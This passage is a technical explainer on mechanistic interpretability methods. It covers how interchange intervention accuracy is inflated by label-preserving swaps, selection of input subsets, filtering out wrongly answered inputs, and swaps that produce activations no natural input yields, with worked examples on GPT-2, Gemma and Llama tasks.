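2. Sort the inputs by their number of successes and add them to a group one at a time, stopping before the average weight falls below a chosen threshold.
3. Keep the causal model with the largest group, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.

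The threshold sets how faithful the combined model must be, as measured by IIA. The combined model's strength is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. A higher threshold generally leaves fewer inputs explained, so Pîslar and colleagues report strength at thresholds of 80%, 90%, 95% and 100%.

They applied this to GPT-2 small on the addition task described earlier, using layer 7, where the partial sums fit only some of the time. Combined models explained more inputs than single ones at thresholds of 90% and above, but not at 80%.

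The second task has 64 inputs, each a logical expression such as "not (not X and Y)". At layer 10, with a threshold of 100%, no single causal model covered more than half of the inputs. Combining a model that stores X with one that stores X′ (the value of X after its own operator) covered 75%, and another combination covered 88%.

These shares need a baseline, because the threshold doesn't require any swap to change the label. X′ is true in 32 of the 64 inputs, and swapping it among those inputs never changes its value, so an ineffective swap would pass every time. X is true in 16 of the other 32, and the same argument applies to them under the model that stores X. Ineffective swaps could therefore cover 48 of the 64 inputs, which matches the 75% share. The swaps in the experiment may have had an effect, but that share doesn't rule out that they had none. The 88% share is higher than ineffective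 swaps could reach for its two variables. Ineffective swaps are a much weaker explanation in the addition task, because no value of x or of x + y occurs in more than a tenth of the inputs.

The threshold also applies only to swaps within a group. If two groups of equal size cover all the inputs, half of all possible pairs have one input in each group, and these pairs don't count towards the score.

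### Turning a subset into a rule

A list of inputs on which swaps succeed is hard to interpret and does not predict whether swaps will succeed on new inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* therefore groups inputs into subsets and trains a classifier to predict which subset an unseen input belongs to, using either labelled properties of the inputs or the features of a sparse autoencoder. To find the subsets, the procedure removes the inputs that the network answers wrongly, then links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions for every variable of the causal model. It looks for large subsets in which at least 98% of the possible links exist, starting from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adding others one by one.

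The clearest result comes from a task with ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?". The hypothesised variable is the position of the relevant statement in the list. The investigators swapped the full activation vector at the last token in layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which answers over 98% of the prompts correctly. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The large subset consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, and most questions about the other six fell outside it. Earlier research had found the same pattern by plotting success separately for each position.

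A rule based only on position, which assigns the first three statements and the last to the subset, gave an IIA of 90% on unseen inputs, with 81% of pairs linked. The classifier that used internal features gave 98%, with 97% linked, but a person can state the position rule and test it on another dataset.

The other two tasks show why the old requirement of a label-changing pair matters. For "(A and B) or C", the search divided the inputs into those where A and B are both true and those where they are not. Swaps almost always succeeded within each subset. But when A and B are both true, the answer is always "true", so every pair in that subset is label-preserving, and even a swap that had no effect would succeed.

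Something similar happened with RAVEL, where the hypothesised variable was a city's language. A subspace trained for it in Llama 3.1 8B with multi-task DAS had an IIA of 14.3% on held-out pairs, and about 10% of pairs were linked. The search found dense subsets for English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the output, so this score is no evidence that the subspace carries the language, even for those cities. The paper concludes that the subspace has collapsed the language variable, since swaps between languages mostly fail.

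The logic task shows a more productive use of failures. After the division suggested "A and B" as a separate variable, the investigators searched for it and found a location with nearly perfect IIA. They then repeated the procedure at an earlier location where "A and B" fitted only partly, and the subsets there differed in whether A was true. This supports the view that the network computes "A and B" first and then combines it with C, rather than computing "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answers but has different intermediate steps.

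### Choosing the subset after seeing the results

Selecting inputs because their swaps succeeded raises the score on those inputs, even if the failures were random, and the effect is larger for smaller subsets. In the example of 1,000 inputs with 90% of the links present at random, a search could find a set of nearly 70 inputs with a perfect score. Choosing the 500 inputs with the most links would raise the share of links among them by only about 1.5 percentage points. Selection alone could therefore explain a perfect score on 5% of the inputs, but it would be hard for it to explain a score of 98% on half of them.

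An investigator can use held-out inputs to test whether the subset reflects a stable difference between inputs. The investigator fixes the rule for membership, applies it to new inputs before running any swaps, and then measures IIA on the inputs that qualify. If the earlier failures were random, IIA would fall back to the overall average. The position rule for the ten statements passed this kind of test. The investigator should also report what share of new inputs the rule accepts, because a narrower rule can raise accuracy by accepting fewer inputs.

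Testing on held-out inputs can't show that the swaps within a subset are informative. The test on English-speaking cities would also score about 98% on new cities, because most swaps would still leave the label unchanged. Restricting the inputs changes the share of label-preserving pairs, so the score for doing nothing must be recalculated for each subset.

### Keeping only correctly answered inputs

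The most common restriction on inputs is to discard those the network answers wrongly. The usual reason, also given in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, is to separate failures of the interpretation from the network's failures at the task.

The filter removes a larger share of pairs than of inputs, because both the base and the source have to pass. At an accuracy of 80%, 64% of random pairs remain. The filter can also make a comparison between networks uneven, because it can leave them with different inputs. If Geiger and colleagues had drawn their inputs from the MQNLI test set, the filter would have kept 88.5% of them for BERT and 46.3% for the LSTM.

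The filter causes a worse problem when the network's mistakes are the best evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose a network has to compute "(A and B) or C" but outputs C. It is wrong only when A and B are true and C is false, which is one case in eight, so its accuracy is 87.5%. The hypothesis is that the tested location carries the full answer, but it carries C. On inputs the network answers correctly, C equals the full answer, so every swap succeeds and the IIA is 100%. Without the filter, the swap fails for every source that the network answers wrongly, and the IIA is 87.5%.

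Testing "A and B" as a separate variable would still expose this network after filtering, but the failure would not be apparent from the average. Of the seven remaining combinations, three have C false and one has A and B both true. The label changes only when the base is one of those three and the source is the one with A and B both true, which happens in 3 of 49 pairs. The network fails on all three pairs and still has an IIA of 94%.

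Muratore and Mathis measured the filter's effect in one case. Their method scored 90.24% with the filter and 89.34% without it. That difference is about one pair on a test of 122 pairs, the size of the benchmark's test for answer position. The filter evidently mattered little there, but we can't assume the same for a network that is often wrong.

If the investigator removes the inputs that the network answers incorrectly, the conclusion that the network follows the algorithm applies only to the remaining inputs. To extend it to the removed inputs, the investigator has to test them separately and decide whether the expected outputs should come from the correct answers or from the network's own answers. The report should give at least the network's accuracy and the number of inputs removed.

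### Activations that no input produces

Even when both inputs are ordinary, a swap can create activations that the network never has on any input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose a layer has two activations, and its natural states fill a circle of radius r. Let u be the source's position relative to the centre and v the base's. Swapping the first activation gives a state at the position (u₁, v₂), whose squared distance from the centre is

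$$u_1^2+v_2^2$$

With the source at (r, 0) and the base at (0, r), the new state is at (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. If both states are drawn uniformly from the circle, about 9.5% of swaps end up outside.

The same argument works for almost any shape. Swaps are certain to stay among the natural states only if the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes, so that every value of the swapped part can occur with every value of the rest.

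Natural states rarely form such a box. Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations for three methods: moving activations along an average difference between two groups, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a subspace found by a version of DAS that also learns the subspace's size. With all three, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

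The choice of source affects how unusual the combined state is. If the source and base agree on everything outside the swapped part, the new state is the source's own state, which is natural by definition. Minimal pairs come close to this. But copying the source's whole state also succeeds on these pairs, so they are the weakest test of whether the network stores the variable separately.

In the addition task, an investigator can choose the source freely and still get a combination that occurs on an ordinary input. After swapping x + y from (4,5,6) into (1,2,3), the causal model is in the same state as on the ordinary input (4,5,3). The investigator can run the network on that input and check whether its activations resemble those after the swap. This comparison isn't possible for the price-task pair worked through earlier, because no prompt with the base's numbers puts the causal model in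 the state that the swap creates.

Unnatural activations don't always invalidate a result. Grant and colleagues call a difference from natural activations harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, or if it leaves the activations within the region that leads to the same output. They call it harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't use, or if it changes the network's behaviour in situations that the test doesn't include. They stress that whether a difference is harmful depends on the claim. A difference that would undermine a claim about how the network normally produces an output may not undermine a claim about the output itself.

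The swap in Makelov and colleagues' toy network is the harmful kind because it works through an activation that is zero on every input. Comparing the swapped activations with natural ones shows this immediately.

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by penalizing unnatural activations while training the subspace. In a language-model experiment with the version of DAS described above, the penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. On small artificial tasks, a variant of the penalty that applies only to the directions carrying the variables improved accuracy on kinds of input absent from training. They present the penalty as a first step because it reduces all differences from natural activations without identifying the harmful ones.
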